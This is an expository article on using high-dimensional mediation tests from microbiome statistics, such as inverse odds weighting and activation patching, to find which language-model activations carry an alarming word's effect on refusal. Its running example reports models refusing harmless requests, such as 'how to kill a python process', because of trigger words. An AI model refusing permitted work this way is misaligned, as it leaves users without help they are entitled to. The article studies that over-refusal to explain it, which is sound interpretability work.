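# Using High-Dimensional Mediation Tests to Find Which Activations Carry an Input's Effect on a Yes-or-No Behaviour of a Language Model

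## Mediation analysis and the inside of a language model

Mediation analysis is a branch of statistics that splits a cause's effect on an outcome into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that does not. Social scientists adopted its classical form in the 1980s, usually with one mediator at a time. Microbiome researchers, who study the bacteria that live in and on the body, have since extended it to hundreds of mediators, because a single stool sample yields counts for hundreds of kinds of bacteria, any of which might carry the effect of a diet or drug on a disease.

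Large language models pose a similar problem. Adding one word to a prompt can make a model refuse a request it would otherwise answer. Some of the model's activations, the many thousands of internal numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer, must carry that word's effect. The tests that statisticians developed for bacteria might help to find them. No published study appears to have run a weighting-based test of this family on a language model's activations, so the case for trying one rests on the mathematics of the tests and on related experiments.

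### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far, draws one, and adds it to the text. It builds a whole answer by repeating these steps. Almost all current models use a network design called the transformer.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain the design by following one token through it. The network first looks up the token's embedding, a vector (a long list of numbers) that holds general information about the token and its position but nothing about the surrounding words. This vector is the starting state of the token's residual stream, which every later part of the network reads from and adds to. The stream then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads,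 which fetch information from the residual streams of earlier tokens and add it to the current one, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each position separately. Attention lets the vector for "bank" take on the sense of "riverbank" when "water" and "mud" appear nearby.

Because every part adds its output, the state of the stream after layer $L$ is a plain sum, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) shows. With $H$ attention heads in each layer it is

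$$r_L = e + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(u_{l,1}+\dots+u_{l,H}+v_l\right),$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $u_{l,k}$ is what head $k$ of layer $l$ added, and $v_l$ is what that layer's feed-forward network added. The residual streams are the only channel between layers and between positions. A head can affect the answer only through what it adds, and the rest of the sum travels on past it, so an input's effect nearly always has some way around any single component.

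After the last layer, the network multiplies the final state by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). The first token of an answer comes from the residual stream at the last token of the prompt. In a chat model, that last token is usually part of the formatting that opens the assistant's turn, not a word the user typed.

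A single number in the residual stream seldom means anything a person could name. Beckmann and Queloz describe the leading explanation, superposition: the network represents more features than it has numbers to hold them, and does so by giving each feature a direction in the vector space and letting the directions overlap. Researchers try to undo the overlap with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild an activation vector $x$ from a much longer list of numbers, roughly as

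$$x \approx b + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j,$$

under a penalty that keeps most of the $f_j$ at or near zero. Each $f_j$ is an SAE latent and $d_j$ is its direction. One latent in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it, and when researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum the model declared that it was the bridge. Whether SAE latents in general match the features a model really uses is still in dispute.

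### Direct and indirect effects

In *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied adults in Houston with newly diagnosed acute myeloid leukaemia. Some received intensive chemotherapy and others a gentler course, and some patients in each group developed an infection during treatment. Intensive chemotherapy might raise the risk of infection by weakening the immune system. It might also raise the risk by changing the gut bacteria, which are a common source of infection in cancer patients. The treatment $A$ is 1 for the intensive course and 0 for the gentler one, the mediators $M$ are the abundances of 134 genera of bacteria in a stool sample, and the outcome $Y$ is 1 if the patient had an infection.

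Statisticians define "through the bacteria" using potential outcomes. $Y(1)$ is the outcome a patient would have under the intensive course, and $Y(0)$ is the outcome the same patient would have under the gentler one. Each patient gets only one of the courses, so nobody can observe the difference between the two outcomes for an individual. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* (Bulbulia, 2024) explains that researchers instead estimate the average difference over a population, which they can do under certain assumptions. The mediators also have potential values, $M(1)$ and $M(0)$, which are the gut bacteria the patient would have under each course.

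The notation $Y(a, M(a'))$ then stands for the outcome under treatment $a$ with the mediators at the values they would take under treatment $a'$. When $a$ and $a'$ agree, this is an ordinary outcome: $Y(1, M(1))$ is just $Y(1)$. When they differ it describes a mixture. $Y(1, M(0))$ is the outcome of a patient who undergoes intensive chemotherapy while keeping the gut bacteria of the gentler course, a combination that no patient lives through. With it, the total effect splits exactly:

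$$\underbrace{E[Y(1)]-E[Y(0)]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{E[Y(1,M(0))]-E[Y(0,M(0))]}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{E[Y(1,M(1))]-E[Y(1,M(0))]}_{\text{indirect}}$$

The term $E[Y(1,M(0))]$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels when the direct and indirect parts are added. The direct part is the effect of changing the treatment with the mediators held at their untreated values, while the indirect part is the effect of changing only the mediators with the treatment held at 1.

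Antibiotics complicate the leukaemia case because chemotherapy leads doctors to prescribe them, and they affect both the bacteria and the infections. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated a variant of these effects that can be used when such a variable is present. They found an indirect effect of 40 percentage points in infection risk, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 74, and a direct effect close to zero. The analysis had only 70 patients, and the indirect effect was no longer statistically significant without adjustment for age and sex, so the estimate is better treated as an illustration of the method than as an established fact about chemotherapy.

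### The classical formulas

Before potential outcomes, researchers defined the same quantities with regression coefficients. Saunders and Blume (2017), in *A classical regression framework for mediation analysis*, write the standard model as three linear equations, here with $A$ for the treatment:

$$E[Y\mid A,M] = \beta_0+\beta_A A+\beta_M M$$
$$E[M\mid A] = \alpha_0+\alpha_A A$$
$$E[Y\mid A] = \beta_0^*+\beta_A^* A$$

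The total effect is $\beta_A^*$ and the direct effect is $\beta_A$. For the indirect effect there are two formulas. The product formula multiplies the treatment's effect on the mediator by the mediator's effect on the outcome, $\alpha_A\beta_M$. The difference formula takes what the treatment's coefficient loses once the mediator enters the regression, $\beta_A^*-\beta_A$. Averaging the first equation over $M$ with the help of the second shows why they agree:

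$$E[Y\mid A] = (\beta_0+\beta_M\alpha_0) + (\beta_A+\alpha_A\beta_M)A.$$

The coefficient of $A$ here must equal $\beta_A^*$, so $\beta_A^*-\beta_A=\alpha_A\beta_M$. In a constructed example, intensive chemotherapy lowers a protective genus by 2 units, each unit of that genus lowers a fever score by 0.5, and chemotherapy adds 0.3 to the score by other routes. The product $\alpha_A\beta_M$ is $(-2)\times(-0.5)=1.0$. The total effect $\beta_A^*$ is 1.3, and subtracting the direct effect $\beta_A=0.3$ also gives 1.0.

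With many parallel mediators, the product becomes a sum, $\sum_j \alpha_j\beta_j$, in which one mediator's positive term can cancel another's negative one. In *Multimedia*, a software package for microbiome data, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish the overall indirect effect, for which all the mediators change together, from the indirect effect of each mediator. The $\beta_j$ come from a regression of the outcome on all the mediators at once, and when there are more mediators than cases, ordinary least squares has infinitely many solutions.

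The two formulas agree because the model is linear. Saunders and Blume note that in other models the formulas generally measure different things, and a yes-or-no outcome such as infection or refusal usually calls for a nonlinear model. The definitions in terms of $Y(a,M(a'))$ still apply, because they assume no particular equation.

### A word that makes a model refuse

Models with safety training sometimes refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. *AOR-Bench* (2026) gives the example "how to kill a python process", which a model may refuse because it reacts to the word "kill" and misses its ordinary meaning in programming.

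Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, scanned 71,583 words for their effect on the internal state of Qwen3.5-4B. They took the ten words with the strongest effect and appended them one at a time to 20 harmless prompts that the model otherwise refused less than 1% of the time. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher with these words than with matched neutral words. In nearly all the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. The ten words are the extreme of a very long list, so an ordinary alarming word will have less effect. Smaller edits to natural text also affected refusal. In harmless prompts that a model did refuse, replacing one well-chosen word with a milder synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 points across eight models, while replacing an inert word changed it by at most 2 points.

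A constructed version of this experiment serves as the running example from here on. A researcher takes 1,000 harmless requests and gives each to a model with and without an alarming word at the end. The roles of the variables match those in the leukaemia study:

| Symbol | Leukaemia study | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | Intensive (1) or gentler (0) chemotherapy | Alarming word present (1) or absent (0) |
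| $M$ | Abundances of 134 genera of gut bacteria | Activations at the last prompt token |
| $Y$ | Infection (1) or none (0) | Refusal (1) or an answer (0) |
| $Y(1,M(0))$ | Infection under the intensive course with the bacteria of the gentler one | Refusal with the word in the prompt but the activations from the prompt without it |

Suppose the model refuses 40 of the 1,000 requests without the word and 360 with it, so the total effect is 32 percentage points. Suppose it refuses 100 when the word is present but the chosen activations are held at the values they take without it. The direct effect is then 10% − 4% = 6 points. The indirect effect, which passes through those activations, is 36% − 10% = 26 points, or about four fifths of the total.

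In a transformer, the direct effect travels along routes that bypass $M$. When the model writes the second and later tokens of its answer, attention heads at those positions can attend directly to the alarming word, without going through the last prompt token. Other routes run through activations the researcher left out of $M$, such as those in other layers at the same token.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that, in the space of hidden states, refused harmless requests lie closer than accepted requests to wordings the model learned to associate with refusal. This correlation between activations and behaviour could appear because the same activations register the wording and produce the refusal, or because some merely register the wording while others produce the refusal. Mediation analysis is meant to distinguish these two cases.

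### How mediation entered interpretability

In the late 2010s, many interpretability researchers studied the inside of neural networks with probes, small classifiers that predict some property of the text from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. According to the survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a few groups had begun to manipulate neurons directly by 2017 and 2018, and the causal approach spread more widely after *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied mediation analysis to the language model GPT-2.

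Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The change of noun is the treatment, the ratio is the outcome, and neurons and attention heads are the mediators. They measured an indirect effect by leaving the sentence unchanged and setting the mediator to the value it would have had with the other noun. On a set of pronoun sentences, editing 10 of the 144 attention heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 matched the effect of editing all of them.

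Heads acted more or less independently in that study, in that their separate effects added up to nearly the joint effect. But in the same model, the separate indirect effects of the neurons summed to only 4.0, while changing all the neurons at once gave an effect of 112.3. A search that scores neurons one at a time would have missed most of their joint effect, which is a good reason to want a test for whole sets of mediators.

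This work led to activation patching, in which researchers run the model on one input, replace a chosen activation with its value from a run on another input, and record how the output changes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a practical application of mediation analysis, also called "causal tracing" or "interchange intervention". According to *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), its early uses included locating where GPT models store facts and tracing the heads GPT-2 uses to identify who received something in a sentence. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call patching a primary tool of the field in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.

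In the notation above, patching an untreated activation into a treated run produces $Y(1,M(0))$, and the drop from $Y(1)$ to this value is the indirect effect with $A$ held at 1. Vig and colleagues instead measured the change from $Y(0)$ to $Y(0,M(1))$, with $A$ held at 0. The two effects can differ when an activation's influence depends on the state of the rest of the model. The terminology also varies. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that Judea Pearl's definition of the "natural indirect effect" holds the treatment at its baseline, while another tradition calls that quantity the "pure" indirect effect and keeps "natural" for the version with the treatment present. Zhang, Wang and colleagues and Saunders and Blume all hold the treatment at 1, and "indirect effect" has that meaning here.

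### Gut bacteria and activations compared

Jiang and Li (2026), in *Microbiome mediation analysis*, explain that ordinary methods fail on microbiome data because there are very many variables, most counts are zero, the kinds of bacteria (taxa) depend on one another, and the abundances are only relative.

Activations share the first of these features, as candidate mediators can outnumber samples. The leukaemia study had 134 genera for 70 patients. A researcher with a language model can easily add prompts, but the number of candidate mediators grows just as easily, since every layer, head and SAE adds more. A study with a few thousand prompts may still have tens of thousands of latents.

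Activations are at least as dependent on one another as microbial taxa, which vary together because they share ancestry and habitat. Each residual-stream state is the previous one plus a single layer's additions, so the states at neighbouring layers are near copies. However, the causal order is known in the network. Within the same token's computation, an activation in layer 5 can influence one in layer 6 but not the reverse, whereas a stool sample doesn't show which genus displaced which.

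Unlike activations, the relative abundances obtained from sequencing sum to one, so if one genus grows, the others appear to shrink even when their true numbers have not changed. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this in the leukaemia data by replacing each abundance with the logarithm of its ratio to the geometric mean of all the abundances. This step does not apply to activations, which can be negative and have no fixed total. The closest equivalent in a transformer is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before it enters each component but does not turn the activations into proportions of a total.

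SAE latents are mostly zero, as counts of taxa are, while the numbers in a residual stream are almost never exactly zero. Methods that cope with sparse taxa therefore suit latents better than raw activations. A zero count can mean that a genus is absent or that the sequencing missed it, and analysts often replace it with a small number such as 0.5 before taking logarithms. A zero latent, by contrast, is an exact result of the SAE's computation, so it doesn't need to be replaced.

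The largest difference is that an experimenter can observe $Y(1,M(0))$ directly in a language model but not in a patient. Nobody can give the same patient both courses of chemotherapy, or give the intensive course while keeping the bacteria the patient would have had under the other course. Medical researchers must therefore infer $E[Y(1,M(0))]$ from people who each show one combination. Inverse odds weighting, for example, reweights treated cases until their mediators resemble those of untreated cases, and its estimates are reliable only if its assumptions about confounding and overlap hold. In a language model, an experimenter can run the same prompt with and without the alarming word, then patch activations from the run without the word into the run with it.

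One reason to infer a mediator's effect statistically, when patching would let us observe it directly, is that inference can take less computation. Mueller and colleagues note that an exact search needs a fresh run of the model for every candidate mediator, and that $n$ neurons can form $2^n$ different sets. By contrast, one ordinary run per prompt records every activation at once, and a statistical test can then work through the candidates without running the model again. Faster, gradient-based approximations to patching also exist, so a test borrowed from microbiome research must be shown to be useful alongside them for choosing which activations to patch.

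## Choosing the input change, the activations and the effect to estimate

### Matched prompts

A mediation study of a language model starts with a change to the prompt, such as adding an alarming word. A researcher can run every request both with and without the word, as a matched pair, or toss a coin for each request and run only the version it selects. Matched pairs make the two groups of prompts identical apart from the change, and each run with the word has a partner whose activations can be used for patching. Random assignment makes the groups alike only on average, but it covers twice as many requests in the same number of runs.

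Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, used matched pairs to study a point of grammar. "Mia and Lin laughed" implies that Mia laughed, but "Mia and Lin pushed a rock" leaves open whether Mia pushed one alone. The models had to judge whether the sentence about Mia followed from the sentence about both. Such models are known to take a shortcut, answering "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. Because the researchers swapped the verb phrase in both sentences at once, the overlap stayed the same, and the shortcut could not produce a difference between the two versions. (The six models said "yes" to nearly everything, so the researchers measured the change in the odds of each answer.)

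Even a careful swap changes several things at once. Replacing "smiled" with "built a house", for example, also adds length and an object, and the measured effect is that of the whole swap. In the running example, adding a word also lengthens the prompt and shifts every token after it. Ending the untreated prompt with a neutral word of the same number of tokens is better, because each token then has a counterpart at the same position in the other run. From here on, "without the word" means with the neutral word in its place.

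The contrast also determines which components can show an effect. Vaidvanathan and colleagues studied GPT-2 on sentences like "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave a key to", where the right continuation is the name that appears only once. They altered the prompt in two ways: exchanging the names, which keeps the repetition, or using three different names, which removes it. One of the heads that help detect the repetition ranked second among the model's 144 heads when the repetition was removed. The same head ranked outside the top 26 when the names were exchanged, because it did the same thing in the original and altered prompts. A head missing from the results may therefore still be necessary for the behaviour.

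Matching and randomisation both rule out the possibility that treated prompts get more refusals because they contain different requests, but neither rules out confounding between the activations and the refusals. Linden (2026) points out in *Ratio-of-mediator-probability weighting for causal mediation analysis* that the mediator remains nonrandom even when the treatment is random. Among prompts that all contain the alarming word, those about kitchen knives may have both a higher activation and more refusals than those about gardening, and the topic could be causing both.

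*Practical Guidance for Conducting Mediation Analysis With Multiple Mediators* (Nguyen, Osypuk and colleagues, 2015) analyses a housing experiment with the same problem. A lottery offered some families in public housing vouchers to rent elsewhere, and the researchers tested whether the neighbourhood carried the vouchers' effect on obesity. The lottery did not determine where each family lived, so they still adjusted for age, ethnicity, household composition and other characteristics from before the lottery. According to Imai (2011), in *Causal Mechanisms*, an experiment that randomises only the treatment cannot establish even the sign of the indirect effect without a further assumption, such as no unmeasured confounding between the mediator and the outcome.

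One might hope to solve this with a second experiment that randomises the activation, and then multiply the two average effects. Imai, in the undated slides *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms*, gives a case in which both averages are +0.2 and the indirect effect is −0.2. A constructed set of 100 requests shows how this can happen:

- For 20 requests, the word switches an activation on, and the activation prevents a refusal.
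- For 40 requests, the activation would cause a refusal, but the word does not affect it.
- For the other 40, the word does not affect the activation and the activation does not affect refusal.

On average, the word raises the activation by 0.2, and the activation raises refusal by (40 − 20)/100 = 0.2. But the word changes the outcome through the activation only in the first 20 requests, where it prevents refusals. Patching gives the correct sign because it carries out both steps on the same request.

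### Recording before the answer begins

Mediation analysis requires the treatment to come before the mediator and the mediator before the outcome. Activations at the last prompt token meet this condition because the model computes them before it writes anything. Activations taken after the model has written "I'm sorry, but I" would predict the refusal very well, but much of the information in them would come from the part of the refusal already written.

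Activations from the answer have a less obvious problem. The alarming word affects the first token that the model draws, and that token affects both the later activations and whether the answer is a refusal. The token is therefore a common cause of the mediator and the outcome that the treatment influences. Nguyen, Ogburn and colleagues (2021), in *Causal mediation analysis*, advise researchers to look for such a variable before anything else, because the usual assumptions fail if there is one. Even if researchers measure the variable, the data generally do not determine the natural direct and indirect effects without further assumptions about the form of the relationships, according to *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (2025).

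To see why, suppose that $M$ is an activation at the fifth token of the answer. Its untreated value $M(0)$ depends on the tokens the model writes without the alarming word, while the outcome under treatment depends on the tokens it writes with the word. The same features of the request, and possibly the same random draws, influence both sets of tokens. An ordinary run produces only one set, so we cannot learn their joint distribution from ordinary runs, even with unlimited data. Comparing only answers with the same first token doesn't solve the problem, because part of the word's effect passes through that token.

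The activations at the last prompt token avoid this difficulty because they are a fixed function of the prompt. They are less informative about a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, because the alarming word can affect that reasoning without acting through them. A researcher could instead supply the same written reasoning to both runs and record the activations at its end. This would measure the word's effect with the reasoning held fixed, which is a different and possibly much smaller effect.

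### A whole layer always carries the effect

Let $M$ be the entire residual stream after some layer $L$, at every position of the prompt. The layers above $L$ have no other input, so once $M$ is fixed, the alarming word can make no further difference to the probabilities of the first answer token. If refusal is defined by that token, then

$$E[Y(1,M(0))]=E[Y(0)],$$

and the direct effect is exactly zero. This is true of every layer in every transformer of the standard design, so "does this layer mediate the effect?" is not an empirical question.

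If the outcome depends on the whole answer, the result holds only if the researcher also replaces the prompt's states below layer $L$ that the new tokens read. The model processes each new token from the first layer up, so attention heads in the lower layers can read those states and let the input's effect bypass layer $L$.

In *HT-MMIOW*, Moroishi, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether the gut bacteria of six-week-old infants carried the effect of antibiotics during pregnancy on childhood allergy. With 412 mothers and infants and 705 genera of bacteria, they obtained a P-value of 0.008 for the bacteria as a whole. The test could have come out either way because antibiotics might have affected allergy by some other route, whereas the result of the same test on a complete layer of a language model would be known in advance.

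Patching the whole layer at every prompt position is a useful check of the software because the result is known in advance. It must reproduce the untreated probabilities for the first answer token, apart from rounding error. If it does not, the code has a mistake. A statistical test is harder to apply to a complete layer, because the prompt can usually be identified from so many activations.

The question becomes empirical when $M$ is only part of a layer, such as the activations at a single position. In the embeddings, the whole difference between the two prompts is at the position of the changed word, and the last prompt token is identical in both. After the final layer, the activation at the last prompt token alone determines the first token of the answer. Attention heads move the effect from one position to the other in the layers between, and an experiment is needed to find which layers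 do this.

Shares of the effect from different layers cannot be added, because the effect passes through one layer and then the next. For example, all of layer 5 carries 100% of the effect on the first token, and so does all of layer 6. Candidates are easiest to compare within a single layer, and a set of activations that spans several layers is best treated as one mediator.

Within a layer, the researcher has to choose how finely to divide the activations. Mueller and colleagues recommend whole layers and submodules mainly as starting points, because there are few of them but each does many things. Attention heads are also few enough to examine one by one, but each head's output vector may serve several purposes, and other heads sometimes compensate when researchers disable one. Single neurons are easy to list, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Directions that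 combine many neurons can match a concept more closely, but there are infinitely many, so researchers need a classifier or an SAE to propose candidates, and its errors then enter the analysis.

### Findings that depend on the axes

A residual-stream state is a list of numbers, and the same state could be written with a different set of axes. For some mediation tests this choice changes the answer. In a constructed example, $M$ has two coordinates. The alarming word raises the first by 1 and leaves the second alone, while a refusal score rises by 1 for each unit of the second and ignores the first:

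$$\alpha=(1,0),\qquad \beta=(0,1).$$

The products $\alpha_j\beta_j$ are both 0, so neither coordinate mediates anything. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are $u=(M_1+M_2)/\sqrt2$ and $v=(M_2-M_1)/\sqrt2$. The effects become

$$\alpha'=\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \beta'=\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

and the products are $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. With enough data, a test of each coordinate would now find two mediators of opposite sign. The sum of the products is still 0. It does not change under any rotation $R$, since $(R\alpha)^\top(R\beta)=\alpha^\top R^\top R\,\beta=\alpha^\top\beta$.

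Patching does not show which description is right. The state is $(1,0)$ with the word and $(0,0)$ without it. In the run with the word, setting $u$ to its untreated value and leaving $v$ unchanged gives the state $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ in the original coordinates, and the refusal score falls from 0 to $-\tfrac12$. This confirms the indirect effect of $\tfrac12$ through $u$, but the patch moves $M_2$ to a value that it has in neither run.

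*Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Mediation Models* (2026) distinguishes a global mediation effect, which corresponds to the sum, from path-specific effects, which correspond to the separate products. The global effect of a set of activations does not depend on the axes, even when the model is nonlinear, because setting all the coordinates to their untreated values is the same operation whichever axes describe them. Hypotheses about whole heads or whole positions don't depend on the axes either, since the architecture fixes the boundaries between them. But the number, identity and signs of the mediating coordinates do depend on the axes, and so does any list of selected coordinates with a guaranteed false discovery rate.

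In the housing study, Nguyen, Osypuk and colleagues condensed 24 correlated neighbourhood statistics into four factors, such as economic conditions and business activity. They used a rotation that tends to make factors easier to name, and a different rotation would have produced different factors. When they used the 24 original variables instead, the estimates of the joint indirect effect were similar, though smaller and less precise.

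Microbiome researchers usually have natural units to consider as mediators, such as a single genus rather than a mixture of two. But some of their methods first convert the abundances into log-ratios, and Jiang and Li show that the meaning of a product then depends on the ratio. In one common system, the first coordinate compares one kind of bacteria with the average of all the others, which is easy to interpret, but the remaining coordinates leave that kind out.

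Until recently, it was unclear whether the numbers in a residual stream are natural units in this sense. Many researchers assumed that the axes were arbitrary. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 12 models from six families in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They matched each unit of one model to the most similar unit of another, measured how strongly each pair correlated on new sentences, and repeated the procedure after rotating the axes at random. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference.

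The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference is small, but the models' own axes gave the higher correlation in all 12 comparisons. They also matched brain recordings and linguistic features better than random axes did, although for some features this was true of only nine or ten of the 12 models. Most of the advantage developed during training. However, the best rotation the researchers could find matched the features and the other models much better than the models' own axes did, so they call those axes "partially canonical".

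These results are correlational and come from models with at most about three billion parameters. They give some reason to test single residual-stream coordinates, but suggest that most of the relevant structure does not line up with those coordinates. The neurons inside a feed-forward network are more plausible as natural units, because the network applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately. For the residual stream, a researcher could use the random rotations as a control. If a test selects about as many coordinates, with effects about as large, after a random rotation as before it, then the coordinates it selected are no more meaningful than random directions.

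### The effect that weighting and patching share

Once the treatment and the activations are settled, it remains to choose the effect. Inverse odds weighting gives each untreated case a weight of 1 and each treated case the weight

$$w(m)=\frac{P(A=0\mid M=m)}{P(A=1\mid M=m)}=\frac{P(A=0)}{P(A=1)}\cdot\frac{p(m\mid A=0)}{p(m\mid A=1)},$$

where the second form follows from Bayes' rule. The first fraction is the same for every case and cancels out of a weighted average. The second is the ratio that gives the method in Linden's paper its name: how common a mediator value is without the treatment, relative to how common it is with it. In a large sample, the weighted average outcome of the treated cases is therefore

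$$\int E[Y\mid A=1,M=m]\;p(m\mid A=0)\,dm.$$

This takes the refusal rate of treated prompts at each activation value and averages it over the values that occur without the alarming word. If nothing confounds the activation and the refusal, the result is $E[Y(1,M(0))]$. If features of the request could confound them, the same argument applies among requests that share those features.

The running example can be extended to show the calculation. Suppose the chosen activation is either high or low:

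| Activation | Prompts with the word | Refusals among them | Prompts without the word | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 352 | 150 | 150/800 = 0.1875 |
| Low | 200 | 8 | 850 | 850/200 = 4.25 |

The weighted number of refusals is 352 × 0.1875 + 8 × 4.25 = 66 + 34 = 100, out of a weighted total of 1,000 prompts. This gives a refusal rate of 10%, the same as patching gave, so the indirect effect is again 26 points. Weighting and patching give the same number in expectation when the weighting assumptions hold and both methods use the same activations and scale.

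Imai describes the crossover design, a counterpart to patching for experiments on people. The experimenter records a person's mediator under one condition, switches the condition, and holds the mediator at the recorded value. The first round must not change how the person responds in the second, and *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) mentions interviewing people again weeks later to make this more plausible. A language model starts each run afresh, so nothing carries over. The experimenter still has to assume that holding the mediator fixed has no side effects.

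The reverse patch puts the treated activation into the untreated run, as Vig and colleagues did. Estimating its effect by weighting means reweighting the untreated cases instead. The effects in the two directions can be very different. Suppose that without the alarming word, the model refuses 4% of requests whether the activation is high (6 of 150) or low (34 of 850). The activation then affects refusals only when the word is present. Patching the treated activation into an untreated run leaves the refusal rate at 4%, so the reverse effect is zero, although the effect in the other direction is 26 points. Linden calls the difference between the two effects the natural treatment-by-mediator interaction.

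Patching the untreated value of an activation into the treated run shows whether restoring that activation would prevent the refusals that the word causes. The reverse patch shows whether the activation is enough to cause refusals without the word. Inverse odds weighting and the reverse patch could disagree widely even if both worked perfectly.

Some researchers define the effect with random draws of the mediator, partly because such effects can be identified from the data even when the treatment influences a confounder. In *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022), $G(a)$ is a value drawn at random from the distribution of $M(a)$ among cases with the same measured characteristics. The indirect effect is then $E[Y(1,G(1))]-E[Y(1,G(0))]$. The direct and indirect effects defined this way add up to $E[Y(1,G(1))-Y(0,G(0))]$. This sum may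 differ from the ordinary total effect because a random draw breaks the link between a case's mediator value and its other individual features.

Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, proves that without stronger assumptions, a randomized interventional indirect effect can differ from zero even if no individual has an indirect effect. Suppose that in half of the requests the word switches an activation on, but the activation does not influence refusal. In the other half, the activation would cause a refusal, but the word never switches it on. No request has an indirect effect, and patching each treated run with its own partner's activation changes nothing. If the activations are instead drawn at random from all the treated prompts, half of the second group receive an active one and are refused, so the random-draw effect is 25 percentage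 points. Patches used to locate the activations that carry an effect within a prompt should therefore come from the matched partner, not from a randomly chosen prompt.

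## Analysing a yes-or-no outcome

In the running example, the alarming word raises the refusal rate by 32 percentage points, of which 26 pass through the chosen activations. Both figures are differences between probabilities. The usual regression model for a yes-or-no outcome, logistic regression, works on another scale. It turns a probability $p$ into odds, $p/(1-p)$, and makes the logarithm of the odds (the logit) a linear function of the other variables:

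$$\operatorname{logit}P(Y=1\mid A,M)=\theta_0+\theta_A A+\theta_M M.$$

The coefficient $\theta_A$ is a log odds ratio, the change in the log odds that comes with the treatment when $M$ stays the same. It resembles $\beta_A$ in the linear model, and researchers have often used it in the same two formulas for the indirect effect. The difference formula can then give a nonzero result when there is no indirect effect.

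### Non-collapsibility

Suppose, in a new constructed example, that an activation registers a sensitive topic. It is on for half of the requests, and adding the alarming word does not change it. Both the word and the activation raise the refusal rate:

| | Activation off | Activation on | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals without the word | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Refusals with the word | 50% | 90% | 70% |
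| Difference in points | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Log odds ratio | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.69 |

The word does not affect the activation, so none of the word's effect on refusal can pass through it. The word's log odds ratio is 1.69 in a logistic regression that leaves out the activation and 2.20 in one that includes it. The difference formula subtracts the second from the first and gives an indirect effect of −0.50 (calculated before rounding), as if the activation prevented some of the refusals that the word causes. Inverse odds weighting correctly gives 0. The activation is equally common with and without the word, so every case has a weight of 1 and the weighted refusal rate is 70%, the same as the unweighted rate.

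Statisticians call this property of the odds ratio non-collapsibility. It arises because the logit is steeper near 0 and 1 than in the middle. Going from 10% to 50% adds 2.20 to the log odds, while going from 30% to 50% adds 0.85. Averaging over the two groups moves the refusal rates towards the middle, where the same 40-point difference produces a smaller change in log odds. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) stresses that non-collapsibility differs from confounding and that differences between probabilities do not have this property.

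The size of the error depends on how strongly the treatment and the other variable each affect the outcome, according to *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*. In a language model, the difference formula's error is therefore largest for activations that predict refusal well but do not respond to the word, such as those that encode the topic of the request.

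Non-collapsibility can also hide a real mediator. If the refusal rates in the four cells of the example stay the same, but the word raises the share of prompts with the activation on from 37.5% to 62.5%, the overall refusal rate is 25% without the word and 75% with it. The word's log odds ratio is then 2.20 whether or not the analysis includes the activation. The difference formula therefore gives zero, although 10 percentage points of the increase in refusals pass through the activation.

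### Other formulas, and the scale of the answer

The product formula avoids this error because the word has no effect on the activation in the first example, so the product is zero. Rijnhart, Valente and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Mediation Analysis for Models with a Binary Mediator*, prefer it to the difference formula for this reason. The size of the product is harder to interpret. In one of their examples, a treatment raises the probability of a yes-or-no mediator from 0.20 to 0.50, and the mediator adds 0.40 to the log odds of the outcome. The product is 0.12 if the first effect is measured as a difference in probability and 0.56 if it is measured as a log odds ratio.

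*Causal organic indirect and direct effects* (2019) proves that if the mediator has only two values, the product formula is exact on the probability scale, even for a yes-or-no outcome. In the running example, the word raises the share of prompts with a high activation from 15% to 80%, and among prompts with the word, a high activation raises the refusal rate from 4% to 44%. The product of these two increases is 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26, the same 26 points as before. Real activations are continuous, and there are hundreds of them, so this result seldom applies.

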